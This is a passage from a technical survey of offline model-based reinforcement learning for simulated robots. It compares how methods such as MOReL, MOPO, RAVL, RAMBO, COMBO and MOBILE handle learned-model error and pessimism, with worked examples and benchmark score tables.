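MOReL scored higher than MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d logs and lower on all four HalfCheetah logs. One possible reason is that a fall ends the run for Hopper and Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah, so avoiding uncertain states helps HalfCheetah less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the HALT state, because MOReL also used much longer rollouts and a different way of training the policy. Tuning also affects the results, as Lu and colleagues' re-tuned penalty averaged 65.2 on these logs, level with MOReL.

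A more direct test compared the full method with a version that lacked only the HALT state. On logs from partly trained policies, the version without HALT at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but after a few hundred policy updates its return on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly. With HALT, the return rose almost steadily during training, and the return in the model never substantially exceeded the return in the true environment, as the upper bound predicts, although the disagreement test carries no guarantee.

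Ending imagined rollouts early can't make up for poor data. On Hopper, MOReL scored 3,642 when trained on a log from a partly trained policy and 2,354 on an equally large log from an untrained one. On Ant, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001.

### Hard cutoff against soft penalty

Suppose the hopping robot's current gait earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. A faster gait earns 1.2 per step, for a return of 120, but to reach it the robot must first pass through two poorly covered landings that earn 1 each. If the model is right, crossing them to reach the faster gait returns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 120, or about 119.6. The value of crossing under each defence is as follows.

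| Defence | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119.6 | cross |
| Penalty of 5 per landing | 109.7 | cross |
| Penalty of 20 per landing | 79.8 | stay |
| Cutoff, landings above the threshold | −98 | stay |
| Cutoff, landings below the threshold | 119.6 | cross |

The cutoff leaves out any reward that comes after the landings. If the faster gait were worth 1,000, the policy would cross under either penalty, but the cutoff would still assign −98. If the landings fall just below the threshold, the cutoff does not penalize them.

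Suppose the model is wrong and the robot really falls half the time at each landing. Crossing is then worth only about 31, so the policy with a penalty of 5 loses 69 by crossing. The cutoff prevents this loss. A penalty as large as MOPO's theory requires would also prevent it, since the required penalty is about 59 per landing when the model misplaces half the probability. Penalties used in practice are far smaller, so a soft penalty can let a policy cross when it shouldn't.

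The two guarantees differ for policies that take only a few risky steps. Suppose an optimal policy's only doubtful steps are 10 and 11, where the model misplaces 2% of the probability. For rewards between −1 and 1, MOPO's theorem limits the loss to about 14, because it adds up the error over the run. MOReL's limit is about 181 if those steps count as unknown. Raising α to 0.02 makes them count as known, but the α term then grows to 792, more than the entire range of returns.

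In practice the cutoff has an advantage because it depends only on which side of the threshold a state-action pair falls. Lu and colleagues found that disagreement identified the worst predictions much better than it tracked the size of the error. False alarms are a bigger problem in long rollouts, however. If the test wrongly flags 1% of steps, only about 2% of 400-step rollouts reach the end, so the threshold has to be high enough that the test very rarely flags accurate predictions.

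### Deciding how long a rollout should be

MBPO limits its rollouts to a fixed number of steps. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* criticizes this because the model is not equally accurate everywhere. From some recorded states the policy stays near the data for many steps, but from others it leaves within a step or two, so a fixed length stops some rollouts too early and others too late.

Short rollouts don't bring a policy within the safe horizon from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. That horizon depends on the discount factor, and the Q-network's value estimates still include rewards after the last imagined step.

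M2AC, the method in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020), runs a batch of rollouts in parallel, ranks the new transitions by estimated uncertainty, and keeps a fixed share w with the lowest estimates. It also subtracts a penalty from the rewards of the transitions it keeps. In hard-stop mode, a rollout ends as soon as M2AC discards one of its transitions, so with w = 0.5, half the rollouts survive the first step and 3% survive five. In non-stop mode, every rollout runs to full length, and M2AC discards only the individual transitions outside the kept share. Non-stop mode suits the error pattern that Lu and colleagues found, in which predictions often became accurate again after a spike in error.

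Ranking predictions by estimated uncertainty works even if the estimate has the wrong scale, as long as it puts them in the right order. But ranking always keeps the same share of predictions in a batch, even when they are all bad. M2AC's estimate compares one randomly chosen network with the rest, and in Lu and colleagues' tests on large logs, an estimate of this kind ranked errors little better than chance. Pan and colleagues, who worked online with far less data, report that on a noisy version of HalfCheetah, MBPO was sensitive to rollout length, while M2AC could benefit from longer rollouts.

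MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, replaces the ranking with a threshold. It measures how far the predicted distributions of each pair of networks diverge and ends the rollout when the average passes κ (here a threshold, unrelated to MOReL's penalty). The accompanying theorem limits how much the model can overrate a policy while rollouts remain where its error is at most Δ:

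overrating ≤ 2r_max · Σ γ^t · (t+1)Δ,

summed over the steps of the rollout. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this is about 1 for ten steps and 18 for fifty. The limit grows roughly with the square of the length, so long rollouts are safe only where the model is very accurate.

The theorem assumes that a rollout stops when either the imagined run or the corresponding real run leaves the accurate region, but the algorithm can observe only the imagined one. It also uses disagreement between the networks in place of the true error, so rollouts continue through regions where the networks agree but are wrong. The MACURA paper reports better data efficiency and final performance than earlier methods of its type, in online training on MuJoCo robots.

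Offline planning also uses thresholds. Ni and colleagues describe MOPP, a 2021 method that sets its threshold at the 85th percentile of uncertainty in the logged data and caps rollouts at 16 steps.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a flaw in how rollouts are usually generated. MBPO draws each next state from a randomly chosen network, so disagreement between the networks adds scatter that real experience doesn't have. This extra scatter carries forward from step to step and makes later states less and less like real ones. The paper's method, Infoprop, removes the scatter caused by disagreement from each prediction, tracks how far model error has corrupted the rollout, and stops the rollout when the corruption is too great.

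### Ending an episode or cutting a rollout

The same stopping rule can be harshly pessimistic or not pessimistic at all, depending on how the algorithm treats the stop. Suppose a rollout stops after a transition with a reward of 1, and the Q-network estimates the next state's value at 100. If the algorithm treats the stop as the end of the episode, as MOReL does, the training target is 1, or a large negative number if stopping also carries a penalty. If the algorithm only cuts the rollout short, as MBPO does, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, where 0.99 is the discount factor.

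A future value of zero isn't always pessimistic either. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in a MOReL-style absorbing state but gives that state a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. If a robot receives positive rewards, ending the rollout means the policy loses all the reward it would have received later. But if the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, all future values are negative, so stopping with a value of zero is better than continuing. The policy could then learn to head for states where the model is unreliable. MOReL's large negative reward removes this incentive.

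Cutting a rollout short assumes that the Q-network's estimate at the last state is accurate. Pan and colleagues' bound makes this assumption explicit by using the policy's value in the true environment after the cut. With a fixed log, there is no new data to correct the estimate if it is wrong.

### Training with a perfect model

To test whether model errors are the main problem, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, including the short rollouts from logged states. The networks' disagreement is then zero, and so is the variance of each prediction, because the simulators are deterministic. Penalties based on either one vanish, so MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods reduce to the same unpenalized algorithm. The table gives D4RL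 scores over six training runs, including scores for the remedy, RAVL.

| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
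| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With the perfect model, scores fell from around 90 or more to below 20 on the Walker2d logs and two of the Hopper logs, five of the nine in total. The paper's phrase for most environments, "completely fail", fits those five, but HalfCheetah's scores fell much less. Sims and colleagues also mixed the learned model with the true one in varying proportions on Walker2d's medium-expert log. MOPO's performance collapsed as the model became more accurate, even though they re-tuned λ.

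### States reached only at the last step

Suppose the hopping robot leans at most 10 degrees in every logged state, one step can add at most 2 degrees, and rollouts last five steps. A rollout can then reach a lean of 19 degrees only at the fifth step, because four steps reach at most 18. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

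The rollout's final transition goes from step four to step five, so the 19-degree state enters the training data as a next state. The target for step four depends on the Q-network's value for that state. But the rollout has stopped, so no transition starts at 19 degrees, and the network never receives a target that would correct its value there. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, so overestimates get into the targets more often than underestimates.

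Bootstrapping then passes the error back. An overestimate of ε at the last state raises the target four steps earlier by γ⁴ε, which is 0.96ε at γ = 0.99. In a neural network, raising the estimate at step four also tends to raise the estimate for the similar state at step five, which raises the target again, so the values can grow without limit. A Q-function stored as a table with a separate entry for each state would not have this feedback. Fresh experience would break the loop in online training, but with a fixed log the starting points never change.

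Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a two-dimensional world where the next position is the current position plus the action. Runs begin in a small square, full episodes last 30 steps, and imagined rollouts last 10. With the exact dynamics, performance under the standard procedure improved for about 25 epochs, after which the policy began to aim for places whose values it had never learned. After about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point on the edge. Training succeeded when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled in training. This is strong evidence for the explanation in this small world.

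Evidence from the robots is less direct. On Walker2d's medium-expert log, unpenalized training with a learned model produced Q-values above 10^10. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10^8 per step, but the average reward in the model was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. On the other two logs checked, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones. Inflated rewards therefore can't explain such large Q-values.

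Unpenalized MBPO did poorly on the D4RL logs, scoring 4.9 on Hopper's medium log, for example. Yu and colleagues attributed this to errors in the model. If Sims and colleagues are right, the Q-network caused much of the failure by relying on values that had never been trained.

### Penalizing uncertain values

The remedy, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), leaves the rewards alone and makes the targets pessimistic. It trains N Q-networks, usually ten, and replaces the estimate of the next state's value with the lowest of theirs:

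target = r + γ · min over i of Q_i(s′,a′).

Like an ensemble of dynamics models, the Q-networks give similar estimates where their data are plentiful, so taking the minimum changes little there. Their estimates tend to differ at states used only as targets. If three networks estimate the value of a 19-degree lean as 90, 140 and 400, the target uses 90. In the two-dimensional world, the estimates varied far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL performed as well as the version given the correct values. An added training term keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

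RAVL takes this rule from EDAC, a method without a dynamics model, but the penalty applies to different cases. EDAC trains on logged actions and computes targets with the policy's actions, so it penalizes any action unlike those in the log. RAVL's rollouts already use the policy's actions, so the unfamiliar cases it penalizes are mainly the states where rollouts end. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the logged behaviour.

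With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 on the 12 D4RL logs, compared with 70.3 for MOPO, 76.0 for EDAC and 80.0 for MOBILE. The main evidence for RAVL is therefore its average of 96.0 with the true dynamics, where MOBILE averages 38.5. That comparison somewhat favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues re-tuned the strength of its diversity term for the true dynamics. The penalty-based methods could not be re-tuned in the same way, because their penalty is zero under the true dynamics at any λ.

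RAVL's scores also rise only slightly with a perfect model, from 93.8 to 96.0 on the nine logs in the table. Either the learned models were already good enough for these tasks, or something other than the model limits the scores.

### Why uncertainty penalties help

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods work by accident. States at the edge of reach, whose values are untrained, tend to lie far from the logged data, where the networks disagree. A penalty on disagreement therefore also discourages the policy from visiting them. When the model improves, the penalty shrinks, but the same states remain at the edge of reach.

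The direct evidence for this overlap is modest. MOPO's penalty and the variance among RAVL's Q-networks had correlations of 0.49 on Hopper's mixed log, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert log and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium log, so one accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in the other. Yu and colleagues' experiment with the true error as the penalty can't settle the question, because the true error also tends to be larger away from the log.

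The result doesn't show that model errors are harmless. RAVL's rollouts lasted one step on six logs and five steps on the other six, too few for errors to compound much. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their benchmarks are unusually accurate, and they expect other tasks to mix both problems. In their tests on robots observed through camera images, RAVL did better with a disagreement penalty than without one. It averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the standard method, a difference well within the spread between runs.

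The experiment also does not cover every method it names. Sims and colleagues list MOReL among those that collapse, because its disagreement test never triggers under the true dynamics. The collapse does occur if the test is part of an MBPO-style loop with short rollouts. But the original MOReL ran the policy for 400 or 500 steps, the full length of its tasks, so with the true dynamics it would amount to ordinary online training.

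Longer rollouts are therefore another remedy if the model stays accurate over the extra steps, since they push the edge of reach outwards. Ni and colleagues accept the edge-of-reach explanation but note that RAVL still depends on short rollouts. They use an uncertainty threshold to lengthen rollouts rather than cut them short, letting each one run for as long as the model is reliable.

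## Planning against the worst plausible model

Reward penalties and early cutoffs discourage the policy from entering regions where the learned model is uncertain, without changing the model's predictions. Robust methods instead consider all the models that fit the logged data and train the policy against the one that gives it the lowest return.

### A game between the policy and the model

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities could be any in a set, and the aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) points out that most work on these problems assumes the set is specified in advance. In offline learning, the set has to be derived from the logged data.

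Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class of candidate models and find the one that makes the logged transitions most probable, m̂. Their uncertainty set M_D contains every candidate m that stays close to m̂ on the log:

average over logged (s,a) of TV(m̂, m)² ≤ ξ,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two predictions and ξ sets how much deviation is allowed. With J(π,m) for the return of policy π under model m, the objective is

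max over π of [ min over m in M_D of J(π,m) ].

Planning against the worst plausible model is a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an opponent then picks the plausible model under which that policy earns the lowest return. Suppose the hopping robot can use its upright gait or a steep lean, and three models fit the logged data.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
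| Upright gait | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| Steep lean | 120 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 30 |

An engineer who trusted only model A, or who averaged the three, would choose the lean. The max-min rule selects the upright gait, which earns at least 68 whichever model is true. If A is true, the upright gait earns 50 less than the lean. If new landings in the log ruled out model C, the worst case for the lean would rise to 90 and the rule would select the lean instead.

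The constraint averages over logged pairs, so it does not restrict the model's predictions for pairs missing from the log, and it barely restricts them for rare pairs. If a certain landing makes up one in 10,000 transitions, being completely wrong about it adds only 0.0001 to the average.

### What the data must cover

Let J_min(π) be a policy's worst-case return over the set, and let π̂ be the policy that maximizes it. Uehara and Sun's argument needs only two inequalities:

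1. J(π̂) ≥ J_min(π̂), because the true environment is one of the models in the set.
2. J_min(π̂) ≥ J_min(π) for any other policy π, because π̂ has the highest worst-case return.

Together they give J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − J_min(π). So π̂ falls short of π by at most the amount by which the worst plausible model underestimates J(π), and the model's errors about other policies do not affect this bound. If model A is true in the example, π̂ falls short of the upright gait by at most 70 − 68 = 2, but it could fall short of the lean by as much as 120 − 30 = 90.

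How badly the worst model can underrate π depends on how well the log covers π. Uehara and Sun measure this with a coefficient C(π), the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of a model's average squared error on the state-action pairs π visits to its average squared error on the log. A large value means that some candidate predicts much worse on the pairs π visits than on the log. C(π) is never larger than the greatest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the log. For example, if π spends 10% of its time on landings that make up 0.1% of the log, the ratio for landings is 100.

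With rewards between 0 and 1, effective horizon h, n logged transitions and |M| candidate models, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c₁ · h² · √( C(π) · ln(c₂|M|/δ) / n )

for every policy π at once, where c₁ and c₂ are constants whose values the theorem leaves open. A ratio of 100 makes the bound ten times as large as a ratio of 1, and it takes 100 times as much data to compensate. Earlier guarantees for model-based learning required the log to cover every possible policy, which for the robot would include every way of falling over. Here it only has to cover the policy that the engineer hopes to match.

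Pessimism can have the same effect without a dynamics model. Uehara and Sun credit *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) with showing that a penalty inside value learning weakens the coverage requirement from full to partial. Their comparison table limits this result to linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They note below the table that the partial-coverage version depends on a later argument.

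The guarantee is weak for a robot. With h = 100, a million transitions, a million candidate models, δ = 0.01 and both constants equal to 1, it allows a shortfall of up to about 43 out of a maximum return of 100, even when C(π) = 1. A class of neural networks is far richer than a million models, which weakens the guarantee further.

The theorem's assumptions also fail in practice. It requires the true dynamics to be in the candidate class, but a network that predicts a single bell curve cannot represent a foot that either grips or slides. If the true dynamics lie outside the set, the first inequality fails. The theorem also treats transitions as independent draws, whereas a log consists of whole runs. Computing C(π) requires the true dynamics. Finally, the theorem assumes an exact solution to the game, but Uehara and Sun's paper does not show how to compute one for neural networks.

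### Training the model as the opponent

RAMBO, the method of Rigter and colleagues, is a practical approximation. It adapts an online technique in which a second policy disturbs the robot during training, for example by pushing it in the simulator. RAMBO has no second policy. The dynamics model itself is the adversary, and training gives it the loss

w · V(π) − average over the log of log m(s′,r | s,a).

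V(π) is the policy's value under the model, and w is a small weight, 0.0003 on the robots. Minimizing the first term makes the model unfavourable to the policy, while minimizing the second keeps it accurate on the logged data. The accuracy term dominates on logged pairs, but elsewhere only the network's tendency to generalize limits the adversarial term.

To lower V(π), the algorithm needs to know which predictions to change. Rigter and colleagues derive the gradient

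E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)) · ∇ log m(s′,r | s,a) ].

The bracket is the value of an imagined outcome minus the average value of the state-action pair. Suppose a landing has Q = 60, and the model gives equal chances to a grip worth 80 and a slide worth 40. The bracket is +20 for the grip and −20 for the slide, so gradient descent makes the grip less likely and the slide more likely.

RAMBO first fits an ensemble to the logged data in the usual way. It then alternates 1,000 updates of the Q-network and policy with 1,000 updates of the model, for 2,000 rounds. In a one-dimensional test with logged actions between −0.3 and 0.3, where higher states earned more reward, plain MBPO extrapolated the trend and chose an action near 1. RAMBO's model stayed accurate within the logged range but learned to predict poor outcomes outside it, so it chose 0.3, the best action in the log.

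In 2022, RAMBO averaged 68.9 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets (v2), and 57.9 with the adversary switched off and the rollout lengths unchanged. The whole difference comes from eight datasets, because the best reported setting for the other four has no adversary. A third of the difference comes from Hopper's medium dataset, where the adversary raised the score from 47.5 to 92.8. On Walker2d's mixed dataset, with five-step rollouts, the adversary lowered the score from 85.0 to 62.1.

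Rigter and colleagues chose among three settings for each log by testing them in the true environment. They also tried choosing without that environment, by taking the setting whose Q-values were lowest and most stable late in training. New runs with the settings chosen this way averaged 65.5, slightly worse than with the settings chosen by testing. However, they had drawn on their experience with these same logs to come up with the three candidates.

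RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. Its average score over six tasks was 11, compared with 51 for CQL and 20 for copying the logged actions. MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all six. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies are too aggressive there and collide with the walls.

The opponent can instead minimize the difference between the policy's return and a reference policy's return, as in ARMOR, a 2023 method that Ni and colleagues describe. If the upright gait is the reference, the lean's advantage in the earlier table is 50, 18 or −38, depending on the model. The reference always has an advantage of zero over itself, so the best worst-case difference is never negative. If the true model is in the set, an exact solution therefore can't be worse than the reference.

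### Drawing models from a belief

Planning against the strict worst case gives a barely plausible model as much influence as a likely one. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) instead keeps a probability distribution over models, called a belief, and evaluates the policy on models drawn from it with a bias towards unfavourable ones. It derives the bias from a game in which the two sides take turns.

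One way to create such a bias is to draw several models and keep the worst for the current policy. Suppose the belief gives models A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The lean's values under them, 120, 90 and 30, average 102. If the algorithm draws two models and keeps the worse, it ends up with A 36% of the time, B 45% and C 19%, and the lean's average falls to 89. With ten draws it falls to 51, below the upright gait's 69. Increasing the number of draws moves the algorithm from averaging over the belief toward planning for the strict worst case.

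The biased draws amount to a new belief with different weights, which depend on the policy. With two draws, model B's weight rises from 30% to 45% when the algorithm evaluates the lean, for which B is the middle case. B is the best case for the upright gait, so when the algorithm evaluates the gait, it keeps B only if both draws are B, and B's weight falls to 9%. Guo and colleagues call this reweighted belief a pessimism-modulated dynamics belief.

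They object to reward penalties because rewards and dynamics are different things. They argue that penalizing the current reward for uncertainty about the next state may produce an unexpected trade-off between using the model and avoiding risk. For example, a penalty of 20 on a landing is the same whether the uncertain outcome is a stumble or a fall. Changing the model instead moves the simulated robot to the bad outcome, and the Q-network estimates the value of that state.

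### A reward penalty as a softened game

The two approaches are closer than this objection suggests. In an appendix, Ni and colleagues show that a penalty like MOPO's follows from the game if a price replaces the hard limit on the opponent. Let m* be a reference model. The opponent may now choose any model m, but it pays η for each unit of KL divergence between m and m*:

max over π of min over m of [ J(π,m) + η · E KL(m, m*) ].

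At a single state and action, the opponent minimizes the average next-state value plus the price. A standard duality formula gives the minimum exactly, and for large η it has a simple approximation:

−η · log E[exp(−V(s′)/η)] ≈ E[V(s′)] − Var[V(s′)]/(2η),

with the averages and the variance taken under m*. The neglected terms shrink as 1/η². (The appendix prints 1/η³, but the expansion it uses gives 1/η².) Putting this into the Bellman equation yields

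Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − (γ/2η) · Var[V(s′)].

This is a reward penalty with λ = γ/(2η) and u equal to the variance of the next state's value. A larger λ corresponds to a more powerful opponent, one that is penalized less for departing from the learned model.

For example, after a landing the robot might either stay up, in a state worth 80, or fall, in a state worth 0, with equal probability under m*. The average value is 40 and the variance is 1,600.

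| Price η | Chance of a fall the opponent picks | Exact value | Value from the variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 69% | 32.2 | 32 |
| 20 | 98% | 13.5 | 0 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 3.5 | −120 |

At η = 100 the penalty and the game agree. At η = 5 the penalized value is −120, although the worst possible outcome, a fall, is worth 0. A reward penalty with a large λ can therefore be more pessimistic than planning against the worst model, which may be part of why heavy penalties make policies behave oddly.

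MOPO differs from the formula in several ways. The variance in the derivation comes from randomness in the true dynamics, so it is zero in the deterministic robot simulators. Ni and colleagues treat the variance across an ensemble as a practical substitute, which also includes epistemic uncertainty. The formula also uses the variance of the next state's value, whereas MOPO uses the predicted spread of the state itself.

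The KL penalty is a limitation because it becomes infinite if the opponent gives any probability to an outcome that m* rules out. If every network in the ensemble predicts a grip, this opponent can't introduce a slide. The set of models that RAMBO approximates has no such restriction outside the logged data, so planning against it can in principle guard against errors that the whole ensemble shares.

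The same appendix fits many model-free methods, which bootstrap only from logged actions, into the game. Ni and colleagues prove that this restriction amounts to an opponent who must reproduce the recorded transitions at logged state-action pairs but can send the robot from any other pair to an absorbing state with the lowest reward. This is the harshest possible treatment of unlogged actions, and it closely resembles MOReL's HALT state.

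### Lowering the values of imagined pairs

COMBO applies pessimism to the Q-network while still training on imagined rollouts. Its update, in the version by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, chooses the Q-function that minimizes

β · (average Q on imagined pairs − average Q on logged pairs) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²,

where β sets the strength of the pessimism and the target is the usual r + γQ(s′,a′). The last average runs over a mixture of logged pairs, with share f, and imagined ones.

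If Q were a table with a separate entry for each pair, setting the derivative to zero would give

Q(s,a) = target − β · (p_model − p_log) / p_mix.

The p's are the pair's frequencies in the imagined data, the log and the mixture. With f = 0.5, a landing that makes up 2% of the imagined data and never appears in the log has a p_mix of 1%, so its value drops by 2β. A pair equally common in both keeps its value. A pair that makes up 1% of the imagined data and 3% of the log gains β.

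This rule doesn't use an uncertainty estimate, so its penalty doesn't shrink when an ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction. But it also ignores the model's accuracy, and penalizes a correct prediction about an unlogged landing as much as a false one. The penalty is also limited. When f = 0.5, the rule can lower each update target by at most 2β. If β is 5 and the model overrates the landing by 50, subtracting 10 won't keep the policy away.

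Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that COMBO's values are less conservative than those of earlier model-free methods, and that it has a guarantee of safe improvement over the logged behaviour. They report that it generalized best of the methods they compared on three tasks that required new behaviour. They say they have no way to find, from the log alone, one setting that suits every dataset.

Pessimism from the start of training may leave a policy stuck on mediocre actions. Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO and COMBO on a problem with a single action and four separate ranges of logged actions, the best of which earned 1.5 on average. Over 20 runs, RAMBO earned 1.49, while COMBO earned 1.41 even after a search over five values of β. COMBO's values were low between the logged ranges throughout training, so a policy that improves by small steps could get stuck on a mediocre range. RAMBO's values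 started out too high in these gaps and fell as the adversary learned, which gave the policy time to cross them, but RAMBO may need more training to find a good policy.

### Penalizing disagreement about value

MOBILE (2023) keeps the ensemble and the penalty but measures disagreement in the quantity that training uses. For an imagined transition, the target is

r + γQ(s′,a′) − λ · std over i of [ r_i + γQ(s′_i,a′_i) ],

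where network i predicts the reward r_i and next state s′_i, and the policy picks a′_i there. If two of three networks predict a next state worth 80 and the third a fall worth 0, and each predicts a reward of 1, a penalty with λ = 1 lowers the average target from 53.8 to 16.5 at γ = 0.99.

This is close to the penalty from the softened game, but it uses a standard deviation instead of a variance. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between outcomes, so the penalty is less likely to become absurdly large when values are large. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that this estimate is significantly closer to the true Bellman error than those of the methods it compared. However, the estimate relies on the Q-network, and identical errors in the networks' predictions are still not penalized. The penalty also disappears when the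 models become exact, which is why MOBILE failed when Sims and colleagues gave it the true dynamics.

The table shows D4RL scores for each type of v2 log, averaged over three robots. The RAMBO scores come from the RAMBO paper, and the rest come from Ni and colleagues.

| Type of log | MOPO (2020) | COMBO (2021) | RAMBO (2022) | MOBILE (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.9 | 21.2 | 24.4 | 29.7 |
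| mixed | 87.1 | 66.9 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| medium | 73.3 | 77.8 | 85.8 | 89.6 |
| medium-expert | 95.1 | 101.5 | 81.8 | 112.0 |
| All 12 logs | 70.3 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 80.0 |

COMBO scores higher than MOPO on the medium and medium-expert logs, but about 5 points lower on the random logs and 20 points lower on the mixed ones. The gap on mixed logs is plausibly larger because their varied data make the model accurate in many states that are rare in the log, and COMBO lowers values there anyway. RAMBO is strongest on the medium logs but the weakest of the four methods on medium-expert. Rigter and colleagues consider this weakness a minor concern because copying the best tenth of the runs already works well on medium-expert data.

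How the adversarial approach compares with a reward penalty depends on which MOPO results are used. In 2022 Rigter and colleagues listed MOPO at an average of 34 on the v2 logs, half of RAMBO's score. In the stronger results that Ni and colleagues collected, MOPO is level with RAMBO and ahead of COMBO. MOBILE's lead over MOPO is better supported, but about 80% of it comes from three logs: Hopper medium, Hopper medium-expert and HalfCheetah medium-expert. On the mixed logs, where MOPO already did well, MOBILE's measure of disagreement in values adds little.

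*VIPO*, which has the highest average in Ni and colleagues' comparison, also adds a value term to the model's training loss. Unlike RAMBO's term, which makes the model undervalue the policy, VIPO's term penalizes inconsistency between the values the model implies and those estimated from the data, so that the model's remaining errors distort value less.

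## How much pessimism to use, and the case for less

Every pessimistic method has a setting that controls how pessimistic it is, such as MOPO's λ, MOReL's β or the weight on RAMBO's adversary. Too small a value lets the policy exploit the model, and too large a value keeps the policy close to the logged data. Most researchers choose the value by running candidate policies, which an engineer with only a log can't do.

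### Choosing λ without test runs

The MOPO, MOReL and RAMBO papers all did so. Ni and colleagues, who argue that offline learning can often do without penalties, call this common practice and follow it themselves. Their method, NEUBAY, has no λ, but for each log they sweep the learning rate of the networks that read the robot's history and κ, the weight of real transitions in training, then report the best result.

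Reporting the best result brings back the winner's curse. Suppose four settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 5 points too high on average. Published scores may have this bias wherever the runs used to choose a setting are also the runs reported. The bias grows with the number of settings tried and the noise in each score.

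Few methods have chosen their settings from the log alone. Rigter and colleagues' rule based on Q-values lowered RAMBO's score by about 3 points. Lu and colleagues' automatic adjustment of λ scored about 16 points below their search, which used test runs, although the automatic version kept more of the other settings fixed. Both methods still relied on choices made with the benchmark in mind.

Ni and colleagues suggest scoring candidates inside the learned models instead, citing 2025 work by Fellows and colleagues. This needs no test runs, but a policy that exploits an error shared by the whole ensemble would still score well.

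### What a heavy penalty gives up

Ni and colleagues illustrate the downside of too much pessimism with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, that each give a random reward of 1 or 0. Arm 0 gives a 1 half the time. The logged data contains runs of 100 pulls, all on arm 0, so it has no information about arm 1. The models in an ensemble trained on this data make similar predictions for arm 0 but widely different ones for arm 1, where the estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large.

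One agent subtracts λ times this uncertainty from each reward. With a large enough λ, it always pulls arm 0 and earns 0.5 per pull, however good arm 1 is. The other agent has no penalty. It trains on all the reward models in the ensemble, and its policy can depend on its earlier pulls and their rewards. At test time it briefly tries arm 1 and then settles on the arm that seems better. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent when arm 1 is worse and much more when arm 1 is better.

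Suppose arm 1 is equally likely to pay out 20% or 80% of the time. An agent pulls it ten times, keeps pulling it if at least five pulls pay out, and otherwise switches to arm 0. The average earnings over 100 pulls are as follows.

| Rule | Arm 1 pays 20% | Arm 1 pays 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always arm 1 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Try arm 1, then decide | 46 | 80 | 63 |

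Trying arm 1 loses about 4 if it is bad and gains about 30 if it is good. But without a record of earlier pulls, an agent that maximizes its average earnings does no better than the cautious one, since each arm averages 50.

A penalty can remove this gain entirely. If the uncertainty is 0.03 for arm 0 and 0.3 for arm 1, the penalty per pull is 0.27λ larger for arm 1. With λ above about 1.1, arm 1 looks worse even if it gives a reward 80% of the time. The penalty also never falls during the test, because it depends on gaps in the log, which the agent's own successful pulls don't fill.

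In an appendix, Ni and colleagues prove that on skewed logs like this one, the policy with the best average performance can beat the policy with the best worst-case performance by a definite margin. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in robotics.

### Training on the average over plausible models

NEUBAY applies the bandit's lesson to robots. It replaces the worst case of the max-min objective with an average:

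max over π of [ average over m of J(π,m) ],

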